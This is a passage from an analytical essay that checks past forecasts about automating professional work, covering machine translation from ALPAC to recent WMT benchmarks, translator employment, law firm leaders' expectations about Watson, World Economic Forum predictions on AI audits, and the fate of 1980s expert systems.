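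The committee printed samples from four systems. The one built on Georgetown's work listed some laboratory animals as "dogs, mice, KRYSY, the maritime piglets". *Krysy* are rats, and "maritime piglets" is a literal translation of the Russian for guinea pigs. In a test on physics texts, people reading raw machine output were 10% less accurate and 21% slower than people reading human translations, and their comprehension was 29% lower. Post-editing cut these gaps to 3%, 11% and 13%. In the earth sciences, it only narrowed the comprehension gap from 25% to 23%.

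ALPAC also doubted that anyone needed machine translation. The US Employment Service in Washington had about 500 translators registered as looking for work and no requests for a full-time translator.

Hutchins (1996), in *ALPAC*, says the report ended substantial American funding for some twenty years and convinced the public that machine translation was hopeless, but that people exaggerate its effect. Projects at Harvard, Michigan and Washington had ended before it appeared, and one at the University of Texas went on until 1975. Nelson (1967), in *Science* soon after the report, named a few American institutions that still had projects, including the CIA. It's hard to know whether the cuts delayed good machine translation. The methods that eventually worked needed far more computing power and digital text than anyone had in the 1970s, so more money for hand-written rules might not have changed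 much.

The report's forecast was good. The committee thought a sudden breakthrough very unlikely but did not rule one out. It quoted Victor Yngve, who led the research at MIT and agreed that the systems of the time were useless without post-editing. Yngve was also convinced that fully automatic translation would one day be feasible and economical, but he said it was "anybody's guess" when. His prediction has held up best of all those from that period, although a government agency could not have planned around it.

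### Software that learned to translate

Machine translation improved when programs began to learn from examples. From about 1990, researchers stopped writing grammar rules and had computers count which words and phrases corresponded to each other in large collections of human translations. These statistical systems output the sentence that the counts made most likely. Bar-Hillel had warned his colleagues not to expect much from statistics.

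Neural translation, which Google adopted in 2016, trains a network on the same kind of paired texts and uses the whole sentence as context. Large language models such as Gemini and GPT also learn from huge amounts of ordinary writing, including encyclopedias, and can take in whole documents. They learn a good deal about boxes and pens without anyone listing the facts, which is roughly the possibility that Bar-Hillel thought too absurd to discuss. They also use context in a way much closer to Weaver's suggestion than to Dostert's tags.

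The field's main contest takes place at the annual Conference on Machine Translation (WMT). In *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025), professional annotators scored AI systems and human translators on the same texts, which the organizers chose for difficulty where they had enough material. The organizers then identified a winning group of translations for each language pair. Human translations were in that group for only six of 15 pairs. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best system, beat the other models in 14 pairs.

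This is strong evidence, but it covers only some of what translators do. The organizers chose news, social media posts, speech, fiction and teaching material so that annotators would not need specialist knowledge. Patents or contracts might have given a different result. The comparison also used only one human reference translation for each text, which isn't necessarily the best people can do.

The human benchmark is now disappearing. WMT (2026) announced that any reference translations for this year's test data would be machine output that people had post-edited or that software had selected and reviewed. *Last Translation Benchmark* (Zouhar, Bafna and colleagues, 2026) reproduces a passage from that test that it presents as typical, apparently a trainer talking about a racehorse. Human evaluators gave GPT-5.6 Sol's Czech version 100%, a human translation and Gemini 3.1 Pro's version 90%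 each, and Google Translate's 70%. An automatic metric scored Google's version highest. One passage isn't enough to rank translators, but this one suggests that ordinary text no longer separates the best systems from people.

Zouhar and colleagues therefore collected 3,456 inputs, covering 109 languages, that people had written or chosen because leading models mistranslate them. One is "The two new nurses share the 100m men's world record." In Czech, the word for "nurses" has to show their gender, and a reader can tell that these nurses are men because they hold a men's record. All three AI systems used a word for female nurses, the same kind of mistake that Bar-Hillel had described 66 years earlier.

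Bar-Hillel's standard for high quality was the average output of a qualified translator, who also makes mistakes. By that standard, the 2025 results contradict him for many everyday texts and language pairs. But his offer to produce sentences that would defeat any program remains credible, since 307 contributors have just produced thousands of them. The researchers warn that their collection does not measure how well the models do on typical text, and Bar-Hillel had no such measure either. He treated the existence of hard sentences as proof that machines would never reach professional quality, but the outcome depended on how common those sentences were and how often human translators made mistakes elsewhere.

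Bar-Hillel was also wrong about which texts would be hardest. In *Can Translation Be Mechanized?* (1954), he listed what a novel demands of its translator, including imagination, some creative ability and knowledge of the author's life. According to Time's *Translation Trouble*, he gave up all hope for literature and aimed at technical prose. At WMT in 2025, literary texts were the easiest for the systems and speech was the hardest. But the English literary text was the first two chapters of an amateur story from a fan fiction site, so the result doesn't show that a model can translate a major novel. The difficulty with speech probably came from errors in the automatic transcripts. Interpreters also have to work from live speech, with no time to go back over it.

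### From glossaries to post-editing

Professional translators first adopted tools that assisted them without translating. ALPAC praised a German military agency in Mannheim where translators underlined the terms they didn't know and a computer printed a list of equivalents for that document. In a small experiment, translators with ordinary dictionaries took 66% more time on average than those with the printed list. Those with the list also made a third fewer errors. ALPAC thought such aids had better prospects than machine translation, which proved correct for several decades.

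Translation memory, which spread through the profession in the 1990s, extends the same idea to whole sentences. The software stores each sentence with its human translation. When a manufacturer changes one sentence in ten of a manual, the software retrieves the existing translations of the other nine, and the translator only has to check them. This saves a lot of time on repetitive commercial documents but very little on a novel.

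Post-editing took longer to catch on because correcting a bad draft can be slower than translating from scratch. When ALPAC had 22 translators try it, eight found it harder than ordinary translation, eight found it easier and six noticed no difference. Post-editing caught on as the drafts improved. *The status of post-editing in the language industry* gives figures from a survey by TAUS, an industry group that promotes translation technology, and from the European Language Industry Survey (ELIS), which, according to the European Commission, an association of translation companies launched in 2013.

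| Year | Survey | Use of machine translation |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | TAUS | 38.63% of respondents |
| 2023 | ELIS | More than 30% of translation businesses |
| 2024 | ELIS | 40% |
| 2025 | ELIS | More than 50% |

The apparent drop between 2014 and 2023 is almost certainly an artifact, because the surveys sampled different people. A group founded by users of translation automation probably reached more enthusiasts. The three European figures are a better guide to the trend, and they rose by about 20 percentage points in two years.

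In early 2026 the ATC, a British trade association, reported that nearly every language company now uses AI in some way, though how much varies widely. That doesn't necessarily mean they all translate with it. Slator's *Five Ways AI Reshaped the Translation Industry in 2025* cites a survey in which 90% to 98% of those using machine translation or language models still did at least some post-editing. Slator attributes this caution to a lack of confidence in the systems rather than a lack of capability. The Czech example with the nurses suggests that confidence and capability are hard to separate, because readers can't tell from a fluent sentence that it is wrong. Bar-Hillel made the same point in 1960 when he argued against programs that produce smooth text with a "95%" chance of being correct.

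The partnership between machine and post-editor that he expected in the near future took about 65 years to reach half of European translation businesses. That figure leaves out text that never reaches a professional, which industry surveys don't count. Someone who reads a Korean product review through a phone app, for example, has used fully automatic translation and accepted the quality.

### Translators' jobs and pay

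*Lost in translation* (Frey and Llanos-Paredes, 2025), the best-known study of machine translation's effect on employment, found that translator employment declined in parts of the United States where more people had taken up Google Translate. The two Oxford researchers' paper, listed under Llanos-Paredes and Frey, compares 695 local labor markets after 2010, when Google released the service as an app. In an essay for Convoco, they say they measured use by regional interest in Google Translate, and that each small increase was associated with a noticeable drop in translators' jobs.

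The correlation could have other causes. If immigration to a city slows, for example, translators there may lose work, and residents may also change how often they look up Google Translate. The researchers therefore used an instrumental variable, something that affects how much people use the tool but has no other connection with translators' jobs, and still found a negative effect.

Bureau Works' *Is Google Translate Replacing Translators* objects that large companies buy most translation, through long-term contracts, and that their purchasing has little to do with what people search for online. Bureau Works sells translation software, so it has an interest in the answer, but its criticism of the measure is reasonable. The criticism doesn't fully explain the result, because a poor measure of business use would normally make a real effect look smaller. It casts more doubt on any national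 estimate of lost jobs based on the local results. A company in Boston can hire a translator in Texas or Argentina, whose lost work would then show up in the wrong place or not at all.

The study also compares places with each other, so it can find an effect even while the profession as a whole is growing, which seems to be what happened at first. As late as June 2024, Michigan Public (2024) reported that "the great AI massacre of translator jobs has not arrived", even at the language-learning company Duolingo. The Financial Times' *How AI has de-skilled translation* has since reported that Google Translate had slowed the growth in translators' jobs, but that the number of translators has fallen markedly over the last five years and their share of American employment is now almost 20% below its peak. Because total employment has grown, the number of translators must have fallen by somewhat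 less than that.

If the newspaper used the official American count, the figure includes interpreters. Live speech is harder for software to translate than text, so translators who work with text may well have lost more than the combined figure suggests. Surveys of translation companies mostly miss book translators, who work for publishers.

Income is harder to follow than employment, partly because many translators are freelancers, who get fewer assignments, or the same assignments at a post-editing rate, instead of being laid off. The Financial Times reports that typical wages for translators are now consistently below those in the economy as a whole. It argues that inferior tools can reduce demand for new work and lower its perceived value well before they replace anyone. Frey and Llanos-Paredes mention a 2024 survey in which more than 75% of translators feared that generative AI would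 reduce their incomes. That is a forecast by the people affected, but employment figures since then have given it some support.

### A forecast that came true late

Whether Dostert was eventually right depends on how generously we interpret "meaning conversion". If we count from 1954 and give him the full five years, the ratio of actual to predicted waiting time differs greatly among three readings of the phrase.

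| Reading of the forecast | True by | Ratio at most |
|---|---|---|
| A laboratory has a working system that gives rough translations | 1963 | 1.8 |
| Anyone with a smartphone can get the gist of a foreign text | 2010 | 11.2 |
| Systems beat human translations in most tested language pairs | 2025 | 14.2 |

In 1963, a European nuclear research center at Ispra in Italy installed Georgetown's system, the source of the maritime piglets. Using that date is too generous to Dostert, who wrote in 1955 that he wanted "clear, complete statements in intelligible language", with no more revision than a human translation needs. The later dates are closer to what he meant, and by those he was off by a factor of more than ten, while Hinton estimated that he himself was off by a factor of about three. The ratios are upper limits, since each reading may have come true somewhat before the date in the table.

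Dostert deserves little credit for predicting the eventual outcome. He expected a larger dictionary and about 100 rules to be enough, but the systems that now translate well don't work that way. His sixty sentences gave him no reason to predict software that learns from billions of sentences. Yngve deserves more credit because he identified what was missing. He thought adequate translation would have to wait until the machine could "understand" the text, and that researchers lacked the basic knowledge to achieve this.

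A forecast that is right about the direction but decades early can still be useful to someone who can wait, such as a government deciding whether to fund basic research. It is much less useful for choosing a career. A translator who was 25 at the time of the 1954 New York demonstration would have reached 65 in 1994, before there was a translation app to compete with. Leaving the profession because of the newspaper coverage would have been a mistake.

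The forecast's failure was just as poor a guide to the future as the forecast itself. By 2010, more than half a century of disappointment had made it easy to assume that machines would never translate well enough to matter. The occupation has now begun to shrink, and a translator who entered it at 25 in 2010 is 41, with more than twenty years left to work.

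## What law firm leaders, executives and auditors expected

Dostert and Hinton made predictions about professions they did not belong to. Law firm leaders know their own hiring plans, and experienced auditors know what an audit involves, so they might forecast better. Consultants and academics have surveyed both groups, and the World Economic Forum has surveyed technology executives about auditing. Surveys also include unremarkable opinions that would not have become famous. The deadlines for predictions in several of these surveys have passed.

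### A Watson for lawyers

In February 2011, IBM's computer Watson beat two former champions at the television quiz *Jeopardy!* That April and May, the consultancy Altman Weil surveyed the managing partners and chairs of the 805 American law firms with 50 or more lawyers for its report *2011 Law Firms in Transition* (2011), and 240 firms replied. In a bonus question, the consultancy asked whether they could envision "a legal 'Watson' replacing any timekeepers" in their firms within five to ten years. Timekeepers are staff who record their hours so that the firm can bill clients for them. Respondents could tick more than one group of timekeepers.

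Altman Weil asked almost the same question in 2015, when 320 firms took part. Slaw's *Law Firms [Slowly] in Transition*, a column in a Canadian legal magazine, gives the full results.

| Answer | 2011 | 2015 |
|---|---|---|
| Paralegals | 35% | 47% |
| First-year associates | 23% | 35% |
| Second- and third-year associates | 14% | 19.2% |
| Fourth- to sixth-year associates | 5.5% | 6.4% |
| Service partners | 8.5% | 13.5% |
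| Yes, but not in 5–10 years | 4.5% | 38% |
| Computers will never replace human practitioners | 46% | 20.3% |

The ten years ended in 2021 for the first survey and in 2025 for the second. American law firms still employ paralegals and hire new graduates as associates. FindLaw reported a recent fall in graduate hiring at the largest firms, but that is far short of machines replacing first-year associates.

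Most of the law firm leaders did not expect a system like Watson to replace first-year associates. In 2015, 65% left that box empty, compared with 77% in 2011. The headline of ABA Journal's *Will newbie associates be replaced by Watson?* gave the 35% who ticked it, which is accurate but makes the profession sound more alarmed than it was. The article also quotes Bill Voge, the chair of Latham & Watkins, who said that his firm would always have first-year associates because "they are the future partners of our firm," a reason unrelated to what software can do.

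Lawyers did get something like a legal Watson. In August 2015 the large firm Dentons said it was helping to train ROSS, a research program built on Watson, in American bankruptcy law. ROSS closed in early 2021 while fighting a copyright lawsuit from Thomson Reuters, which owns the legal database Westlaw. A lawsuit can close a company whose product works, so the closure is poor evidence of what the software could do. But the best-known attempt to build what Altman Weil had described was gone before the second survey's ten-year period ended. The AI assistants that law firms have bought since then mostly run on large language models, which nobody had built in 2015.

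### What a "yes" meant

A managing partner in 2015 who saw a 10% chance that software would do the work of two of her twenty first-year associates by 2025 could honestly tick a box saying she could envision it. So could a colleague who was certain that all twenty jobs would disappear. If 35% of respondents ticked the box, their average estimate of the chance could be anywhere from a few percent to well over a third, and they could have almost any number of jobs in mind.

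The word "any" also makes the 35% figure harder to interpret. Moody (2015), writing for the careers site Vault, suggested that many of the 35% may have meant only that they would hire fewer first-year associates. He thought it absurd to suppose that a third of the leaders of such a conservative profession expected AI to replace their junior lawyers within a decade.

Moody also noticed that twice as many respondents could envision replacing service partners, who mainly do work that other partners bring in, as could envision replacing fourth- to sixth-year associates. He found this odd, but service partners also ranked higher in 2011, so it probably wasn't a fluke. Moody quotes an explanation from Peter Kalis, who chaired the firm K&L Gates: "One-hundred percent of law firm leaders don't know anything about AI." Perhaps some leaders were also thinking about who was expensive and brought in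 no clients, rather than whose work a computer could do.

The Slaw columnist would have asked whether technology would displace a significant part of skilled lawyers' work. That is closer to what most people want to know, but "significant" would still need a number. Each firm could later check its answer against its own records if the question were, "What is the chance that your firm will hire fewer than half as many first-year associates in 2025 as it did this year?"

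Altman Weil's respondents did not bring up Watson themselves, and mentioning it probably affected their answers too. In 2012 the *Journal of Accountancy* asked accountants an open question about which technologies would matter most to them over the next decade. One reply in its *Technology and CPAs* (2012) named client portals, mobile apps and cloud computing, which was a good forecast but unlikely to make headlines. One reply from another profession can't show how lawyers would have answered an open question.

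### Audits "performed by AI"

In March 2015 a World Economic Forum council surveyed 816 executives and experts in information technology about when, if ever, 21 "tipping points" would occur. According to the council's report, *Deep Shift* (2015), 75.4% of them expected "30% of corporate audits performed by AI" by 2025. This question was more definite than Altman Weil's, with a date and a threshold, but the respondents worked in technology and may have known little about auditing. The report illustrated this tipping point with a claim that Watson had diagnosed lung cancer more accurately than doctors.

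The best evidence on the outcome comes from the UK's audit regulator, the Financial Reporting Council (FRC). In 2024 it asked the country's six largest audit firms how they approve software for use in audits. The FRC's *Certification of Automated Tools and Techniques* (2025) reports that the firms were just beginning to deploy AI in the tools that assess risks or gather evidence. Some of these tools use machine learning to examine all of a client's journal entries or revenue transactions and pick out the unusual ones. The firms' only generative AI tools were chatbots and similar aids for staff.

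Use has grown since then. When it published the review in June 2025, the FRC (2025) described AI tools as "moving beyond experimentation" in some kinds of audit work. The regulator has since issued guidance on generative AI and AI agents, according to *FRC guidance on AI tools in audit engagements*, an April 2026 notice from ACCA, an international accountancy body. Examples in the guidance include summarizing board minutes and reviewing contracts to check whether a client has recorded its revenue correctly. The firm and the individual auditor in charge remain accountable for the result.

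If "performed by AI" means that software carries out the audit, the executives were wrong, and the figure for 2025 was probably zero. If it means that an auditor used an AI tool at some point, the figure is unknown. The firms mostly tracked how many teams used their more popular tools, typically to manage licenses, and none formally measured whether the tools made audits better. On this looser reading, 30% is quite possible, especially if it includes the data analytics that large firms have run on journal entries for years, some of which involve no AI. The FRC now requires auditors to document their AI tools in the audit file, so a regulator could eventually count the audits that used them.

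### The other twenty tipping points

A single survey prediction may turn out wrong because of bad luck or bad wording, so it helps to score the whole set. The table shows the share of respondents who expected each event by 2025 and whether it happened by the end of that year.

| Tipping point | Expected by 2025 | Happened? |
|---|---|---|
| 10% of people wear internet-connected clothes | 91.2% | No |
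| 90% of people have unlimited free data storage | 91.0% | No |
| 1 trillion sensors are connected to the internet | 89.2% | Unclear: nobody counts them |
| First robotic pharmacist in the US | 86.5% | Unclear: robots already dispensed drugs in 2015 |
| 10% of reading glasses are connected to the internet | 85.5% | No |
| 80% of people have a digital presence | 84.4% | No |
| First 3D-printed car in production | 84.1% | Unclear: how much of the car? |
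| First government replaces its census with big data | 82.9% | Unclear: Denmark has used registers since 1981 |
| First implantable mobile phone on sale | 81.7% | No |
| 5% of consumer products are 3D-printed | 81.1% | No |
| 90% of the population use smartphones | 80.7% | No |
| 90% of the population have regular internet access | 78.8% | No |
| 10% of cars on US roads are driverless | 78.2% | No |
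| First transplant of a 3D-printed liver | 76.4% | No |
| AI performs 30% of corporate audits | 75.4% | Unclear: what does "performed" mean? |
| A government first collects tax via a blockchain | 73.1% | Yes |
| Appliances and devices receive over half of home internet traffic | 69.9% | No |
| More trips by car sharing than in private cars | 67.2% | No |
| First city of over 50,000 people with no traffic lights | 63.7% | Unclear: Thimphu already had none |
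| 10% of global GDP is stored on blockchains | 57.9% | No |
| First AI on a corporate board | 45.2% | Unclear: a Hong Kong firm claimed one in 2014 |

Thirteen of the predicted events did not happen, one did, and seven are too vague to judge. About a quarter of the world's people were still offline in 2025, which rules out the events involving internet access, smartphones, free storage and digital presence. The one event that did happen was minor. Ohio began accepting bitcoin for business taxes in 2018, but a processor converted the payments into dollars, and only a handful of businesses used the service before the state ended it.

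Several of the vague items had arguably come true before anyone answered the survey. Thimphu, the capital of Bhutan, has well over 50,000 people and uses police officers instead of traffic lights to direct its traffic. The council obviously meant a city whose cars no longer needed traffic lights, but its wording didn't specify that.

On average, 78% of respondents expected each of the 14 events that can be judged, and one of the 14 happened. If we treat the share of respondents who expected an event as its probability, the Brier score is 0.59, worse than the 0.25 from answering 50% every time. That share isn't really a probability, since 78% of people may each think an event only slightly more likely than not. Counting all seven vague items as successes would improve the score only to 0.42, so the conclusion doesn't depend much on them.

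Someone who had said "no" to everything would have been right about 13 of the 14, partly because the council had looked for developments with far-reaching effects and left out everything likely to stay the same. The market research company GWI checked every list of predictions for 2025 that it could find, including this one. Its *Prediction vs reality* (2025) reports that only a couple of the lists were right more often than wrong, and that groups of experts and chief executives did terribly. The most successful forecasters included a scientist with a blog, who had correctly named many things that would not change, and the ordinary Americans who answered a Gallup poll in 1998.

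### The people who said "never"

The World Economic Forum also published an average expected year for each tipping point, excluding everyone who had answered "never". It explained in an appendix that it thought this sounder than giving "never" an arbitrary value such as 50. If that value means 50 years, counting each "never" that way shows how much the exclusion affected the averages.

| Tipping point | Answered "never" | Published average | Average with "never" as 50 years |
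|---|---|---|---|
| AI performs 30% of corporate audits | 5.1% | 2025 | 2027 |
| Over half of home internet traffic goes to appliances and devices | 18.6% | 2024 | 2032 |
| 10% of global GDP is stored on blockchains | 20.4% | 2027 | 2035 |
| First AI on a corporate board | 30.5% | 2026 | 2038 |

The 69.5% of respondents who gave a date for the AI board member expected it in 11 years on average. Counting the others as 50 years raises the average to about 23 years (0.695 × 11 + 0.305 × 50). The published date of 2026 made the event look imminent, although fewer than half of the respondents expected it by 2025 and almost a third thought it would never happen.

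The Forum was right that 50 is arbitrary, since 100 would have given a still later date. The median avoids this problem because it is the same whatever number stands for "never", as long as "never" counts as the latest answer. For audits the median was 2025 or earlier, because three-quarters of all respondents had chosen a date within ten years. The error about auditing therefore came mostly from the respondents' optimism, and very little of it from leaving out the skeptics.

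### A panel of audit experts

Experts who have time to think and can see each other's reasons might predict better than executives filling in a form. A Delphi survey asks a panel of experts the same questions over several rounds. *The Impact of XBRL* (Baldwin and Trinkle, 2011) describes the usual version in accounting research, which has three rounds. In the first, each expert gives the probability of every proposed event and a reason. Before each later round, the experts see the group's average, the spread of its answers and the anonymous reasons, and may change their answers. This procedure keeps senior or loud panelists from dominating the discussion.

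Amelia Baldwin-Morgan used this method to ask what expert systems would do to audit firms by 2001. Baldwin-Morgan published the results in a 1993 article, *The impact of expert system audit tools on auditing firms*, which followed a 1991 Virginia Tech dissertation on the same subject, *The impact of expert systems on auditing firms*. The dissertation's panel of specialists in auditing and expert systems thought it very likely that the systems would affect audit firms within a decade. They thought the most likely effect was that a system would document the reasons for an auditor's judgments. They also expected expert systems to spread expertise within a firm, help with complex analyses, make decisions better and more consistent, and change how auditors were educated.

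Some of this was already happening. The dissertation includes a case study of a firm whose expert system for planning audits helped with documentation and consistency, mostly for less experienced staff. But *An Extension of the Theory of Technology Dominance* (Sutton, Arnold and Holt, 2022) reports that by 1998 the major professional services firms "had all but abandoned" their efforts to develop and deploy such systems, only a decade after calling them vital. *The impact of information technology on the audit process* (Bierstaker, Burnaby and Thibodeau, 2001), published in the year the panel had been asked about, predicted that auditors' main tool would be online audit software that gathered evidence electronically.

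The panel mainly predicted what expert systems would do when used, such as document an auditor's reasoning. Those predictions could hold even if hardly anyone used the tools, and the case study suggests they were right. The panel's broader prediction, that the tools would have a real effect on audit firms in the 1990s, depended on firms continuing to use them. In three rounds of discussion, the panel did not foresee that most firms would stop.

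*The Future of Audit* (Lombardi, Bloch and Vasarhelyi, 2014) nonetheless lists the study among works in which the Delphi method "has been found to accurately forecast future events and trends". The study was published in 1993, so it can't show that its forecast for 2001 was accurate.

Lombardi and colleagues ran Delphi sessions on what auditing would look like in ten years. Their experts agreed that auditors would automate more of their procedures but that software would not replace human judgment. The FRC's evidence from 2024 fits both predictions, but neither was risky, and a single new tool would have been enough to make the first one true. The experts also expected a move toward continuous auditing, in which software checks transactions as they occur. That prediction was bolder, and companies still generally publish audited accounts once a year.

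### How opinion changed after Watson

Altman Weil's two surveys are more useful as a record of opinion, because the firm asked nearly the same question twice. The share of leaders who thought computers would never replace human practitioners fell by 26 percentage points in four years. The Slaw columnist concluded that more than half of those who said "never" in 2011 had changed their minds. That is plausible, but different numbers of firms answered the two surveys, and some of the change may reflect who replied.

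Most of the measured change in leaders' views came after the 2011 survey, as law firms began to hear about, and in a few cases test, products such as ROSS. Altman Weil did not ask the question before the *Jeopardy!* match, so there is no baseline for measuring the match's effect, but two or three months after it 46% of leaders still said "never". Firm size may also have mattered. In 2011, half of the managing partners at firms with more than 1,000 lawyers could envision replacing first-year associates, compared with 15% at firms with 50 to 99, but only six of the very large firms took part, so that half was three people.

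The share of leaders answering "Yes, but not in 5–10 years" rose by more than 33 points between the surveys, the largest increase for any answer. The shares naming paralegals and first-year associates each rose by 12 points. Many leaders had apparently come to believe that computers would replace lawyers someday, but did not expect it at their own firms by 2025.

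## What became of the expert systems of the 1980s

Forecasters had expected a market for expert systems worth billions of dollars, with accountants, doctors and lawyers among the users. A researcher later telephoned companies that had put expert systems to work in the 1980s and asked what had become of the systems. These calls provide more direct evidence than opinion surveys, which can't show whether professionals will keep using a tool after their firm has installed it.

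### How three rules produce advice

An expert system typically held hundreds or thousands of rules in if-then form, according to the Computer History Museum's *Expert Systems* (1985), a text for visitors to an exhibition. Three rules are enough to show the method. Suppose a country's tax law (an invented one) lets some people who work at home deduct part of their rent:

1. If a worker sets her own hours and supplies her own equipment, then she is self-employed.
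2. If she is self-employed and uses a room only for work, then the room is an office.
3. If the room is an office and she rents her home, then she may deduct the office's share of the rent.

A translator wants to know whether she can deduct any rent. The program searches for a rule that ends in a deduction and finds rule 3. To apply it, the program must determine whether the room is an office, which requires rule 2, which in turn requires rule 1. It then prompts her with questions about her hours, equipment, room and rent. If she answers yes each time, and the room takes up a fifth of a flat that costs $1,000 a month, the advice is to deduct $200 a month. The program can also print the rules it used, so an accountant can check the reasoning.

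If a court decided that anyone with a single client is an employee, the program's advice to such people would still be to deduct their rent until someone rewrote rule 1. The new rule would also change the result of every other rule that mentions self-employment, perhaps including pension rules that a different accountant wrote. Schwartz, Patil and Szolovits (1987) explained in *Artificial Intelligence in Medicine* that whoever writes the rules must anticipate how each one will interact with every other. The number of pairs grows from three with three rules to 79,800 with 400. MATIAS, a Finnish bank's system for deciding on farm loans, had a few thousand rules, and Nurminen, Karonen and Hätönen (2002) report in *What makes expert systems survive over 10 years* that it was hard to check and maintain.

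In *Expert systems in UK business*, the consultants d'Agapeyeff and Hawkins called maintaining expert systems a serious responsibility, but far less of a burden than maintaining large programs in COBOL, then the standard business programming language.

### A market of $4 billion

One forecast put the market for expert systems at $4 billion. *Early Expert-Systems* (Gill, 1995) reports that the real market was an order of magnitude smaller, which implies roughly $400 million.

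In October 1987 the British consultancy Butler Cox told its clients that expert systems were past the experimental stage and that the time to take advantage of them was limited. The same year, d'Agapeyeff and Hawkins expected the number of working systems in Britain to rise sharply within a year, although the most experienced companies they visited had only 8 to 12 each and some well-known companies had not yet delivered any.

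Buyers were optimistic too. In 1987 the accounting firm Coopers & Lybrand surveyed 90 of the largest American financial institutions, as O'Leary and Watkins recount in *Prior Surveys on Expert Systems in Accounting, Auditing and Related Areas*. Only 12% were using an expert system, but 31% were developing one, and a third of those that had not started expected to start by 1990. Of the institutions developing one, 93% considered the technology a competitive necessity, but 57% reported no benefits yet.

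Even forecasts for a single year were too high. Paul Harmon, who edited a monthly newsletter on the industry, asked vendors about their sales. *Where Does the U.S. Expert Systems Market Stand Now?* (Cutter Information Corp., 1990), from that newsletter, compares its forecasts for 1989 with its later estimates of American sales.

| Software for building expert systems | Forecast for 1989 | Later estimate |
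|---|---|---|
| Mid-sized tools, mostly $5,000 to $8,000 each | 7,000 copies | 4,500 copies, worth $30 million |
| Mainframe tools | 400 copies, worth $25 million | 237 copies, worth $22 million |

The forecasts of copies sold were 56% and 69% too high. The forecast of mainframe income was much closer. Sales of cheap tools for personal computers also fell short of the 70,000 copies the newsletter had forecast. The table excludes computers and consulting, so its figures can't be compared directly with the $4 billion, but they show how little companies were spending on the software itself. The newsletter nonetheless predicted that 1990 would be a good year and that 1991 and 1992 would be even better.

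### Two-thirds gone in five years

By 1992 most of the expert systems that Gill traced had fallen into disuse or been abandoned, while about a third were still thriving. He took the systems from a 1987 catalogue of commercial applications, located them by telephone and collected detailed information on each one.

Gill found that these systems had seldom failed technically or cost more than they were worth. The most important causes were managerial:

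- The people who were supposed to use the system did not accept it.
- The company could not keep the people who had built it.
- The company had trouble moving from developing the system to maintaining it.
- The company's priorities changed.

The rent program shows how the second and third causes can combine. Suppose an accountant and a programmer build it for their firm, and it works. Then the programmer leaves for a better job. When the court changes the meaning of self-employment, nobody at the firm knows how to change rule 1, and after a few wrong answers the staff go back to looking things up. The program still works as designed, and a manager could have prevented the problem by hiring another programmer, so it makes sense to call the cause managerial. But the cause is also partly technical, because the firm needed a programmer only because the rules couldn't update themselves.

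A company can abandon even a successful system when its priorities change. Nokia used a program called DXCON to configure several hundred deliveries of telephone exchanges, and dropped it around 1997 as the business in fixed exchanges declined. A follow-up like Gill's would list it among the systems no longer in use, although it had worked for years.

In *Expert Systems Usage*, Gill (1996) found that whether people kept using an expert system was related to how it changed their tasks. Peter Hart, who built expert systems, gave an example at a reunion of the field's pioneers, recorded in the Computer History Museum's *AI* (2018). Ricoh, the office-machine company, had a program that told its help-desk staff what to ask next when a caller reported a faulty copier. One or two people built it in a year or two, and the Chicago help desk used it for ten years. Hart remarked that the field had started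 by trying to help doctors, among the most educated people in society, and then found widespread use among low-paid workers with high turnover. An experienced professional may resent the prompting that a new help-desk worker welcomes.

Gill's one-third is the survival rate of systems already in commercial use in 1987. The success rate for all projects must be lower, since it includes those that never reached commercial use. If half of all projects had reached it, and a third of those were thriving five years later, the overall rate would be one in six. The half is only an assumption, and it may be too high for ambitious projects. Gill's rate may also be a little too high, because forgotten systems are hard to trace by telephone. But companies retire ordinary software too, and without a survival rate for payroll or inventory programs of the same age, we can't tell how much worse expert systems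 did.

*A Survey of Operational Expert Systems in Business (1980–1993)* gives a more favorable count. It found records of 440 systems in use and credited many of them with cutting tasks from days to hours or less. But those records came from publications, and Nurminen and colleagues note that published descriptions usually cover prototypes or systems in use for only a short time. Some developers also judged their own work generously. When users of Dendral, an early program for chemists, did not always report back, its developers wrote that "to some extent this is one sign of a successful application." Gill's telephone calls are much better evidence of lasting use than these published accounts.

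### Accounting firms

A 1986 survey for the Institute of Chartered Accountants in England and Wales went to more than 600 organizations in Britain, the United States and Canada. Of the 189 that replied, many described expert systems they were developing. Connell looked at some of these more closely in *The current impact of expert systems on the accounting profession* and found that many were small applications for a personal computer. O'Leary and Watkins report that when a researcher surveyed 148 smaller accounting firms in New York in 1988, only 28 replied, and none of those used expert systems.

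The largest accounting firms went furthest in adopting expert systems. A 1991 list included 43 in use or under development at the six biggest firms. According to Gray, Chiu and colleagues (2014), in *The expert systems life cycle in AIS research*, the firms stopped using them entirely in the late 1990s. Gray and colleagues also counted 315 academic papers on expert systems in accounting from 1980 to 2011, with a peak in the early 1990s. Most of the systems in Gill's sample were already out of use by that peak, so the number of papers was a very poor measure of adoption.

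Sutton, Holt and Arnold (2016), in *The Reports Of My Death Are Greatly Exaggerated*, replied that Gray and colleagues had defined the subject too narrowly. They counted all AI research in accounting and found that it had grown steadily over 30 years, apart from a lull in the late 1990s. They also argued that AI methods were still in robust use as modules inside larger programs that support audits.

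The two teams disagree less than they seem to. Both accept that the big firms had largely given up expert systems by the end of the 1990s, but Sutton and colleagues were counting all AI, including machine learning. A 1980s forecast that auditors would come to rely on expert systems was therefore wrong, even though different methods succeeded twenty years later.

Connell made the best forecast of the period. He expected small systems to find a niche in accounting and large ones to come slowly. He also thought expertise might be more likely to end up inside bigger programs that were not expert systems. His forecast is close to what Sutton and colleagues described almost thirty years later.

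### Medicine

In 1970 the physician William Schwartz predicted in "Medicine and the Computer," published in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, that by 2000 computers would change his profession mainly by "augmenting and, in some cases, largely replacing the intellectual functions of the physician."

Schwartz returned to the forecast in the same journal in 1987, with Patil and Szolovits of MIT. They recalled it as a prediction that computers would act as "a powerful extension of the physician's intellect", and left out the part about replacement. The omission made his forecast seem more modest than it was, whereas retellings of Hinton's forecast about radiologists have exaggerated it.

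Seventeen years into the thirty-year forecast, few if any programs were advising physicians. Schwartz and his co-authors noted that rule-based systems had mostly succeeded outside medicine, for example in diagnosing faults on telephone lines. That subject was narrow, and a missed fault did far less harm than a missed disease. Internal medicine was too broad to put into rules. They still thought it possible that programs able to "greatly assist the physician" would be available by 2000, though very unlikely much sooner. This forecast was safer than the first because it required only that the programs exist, not that doctors use them.

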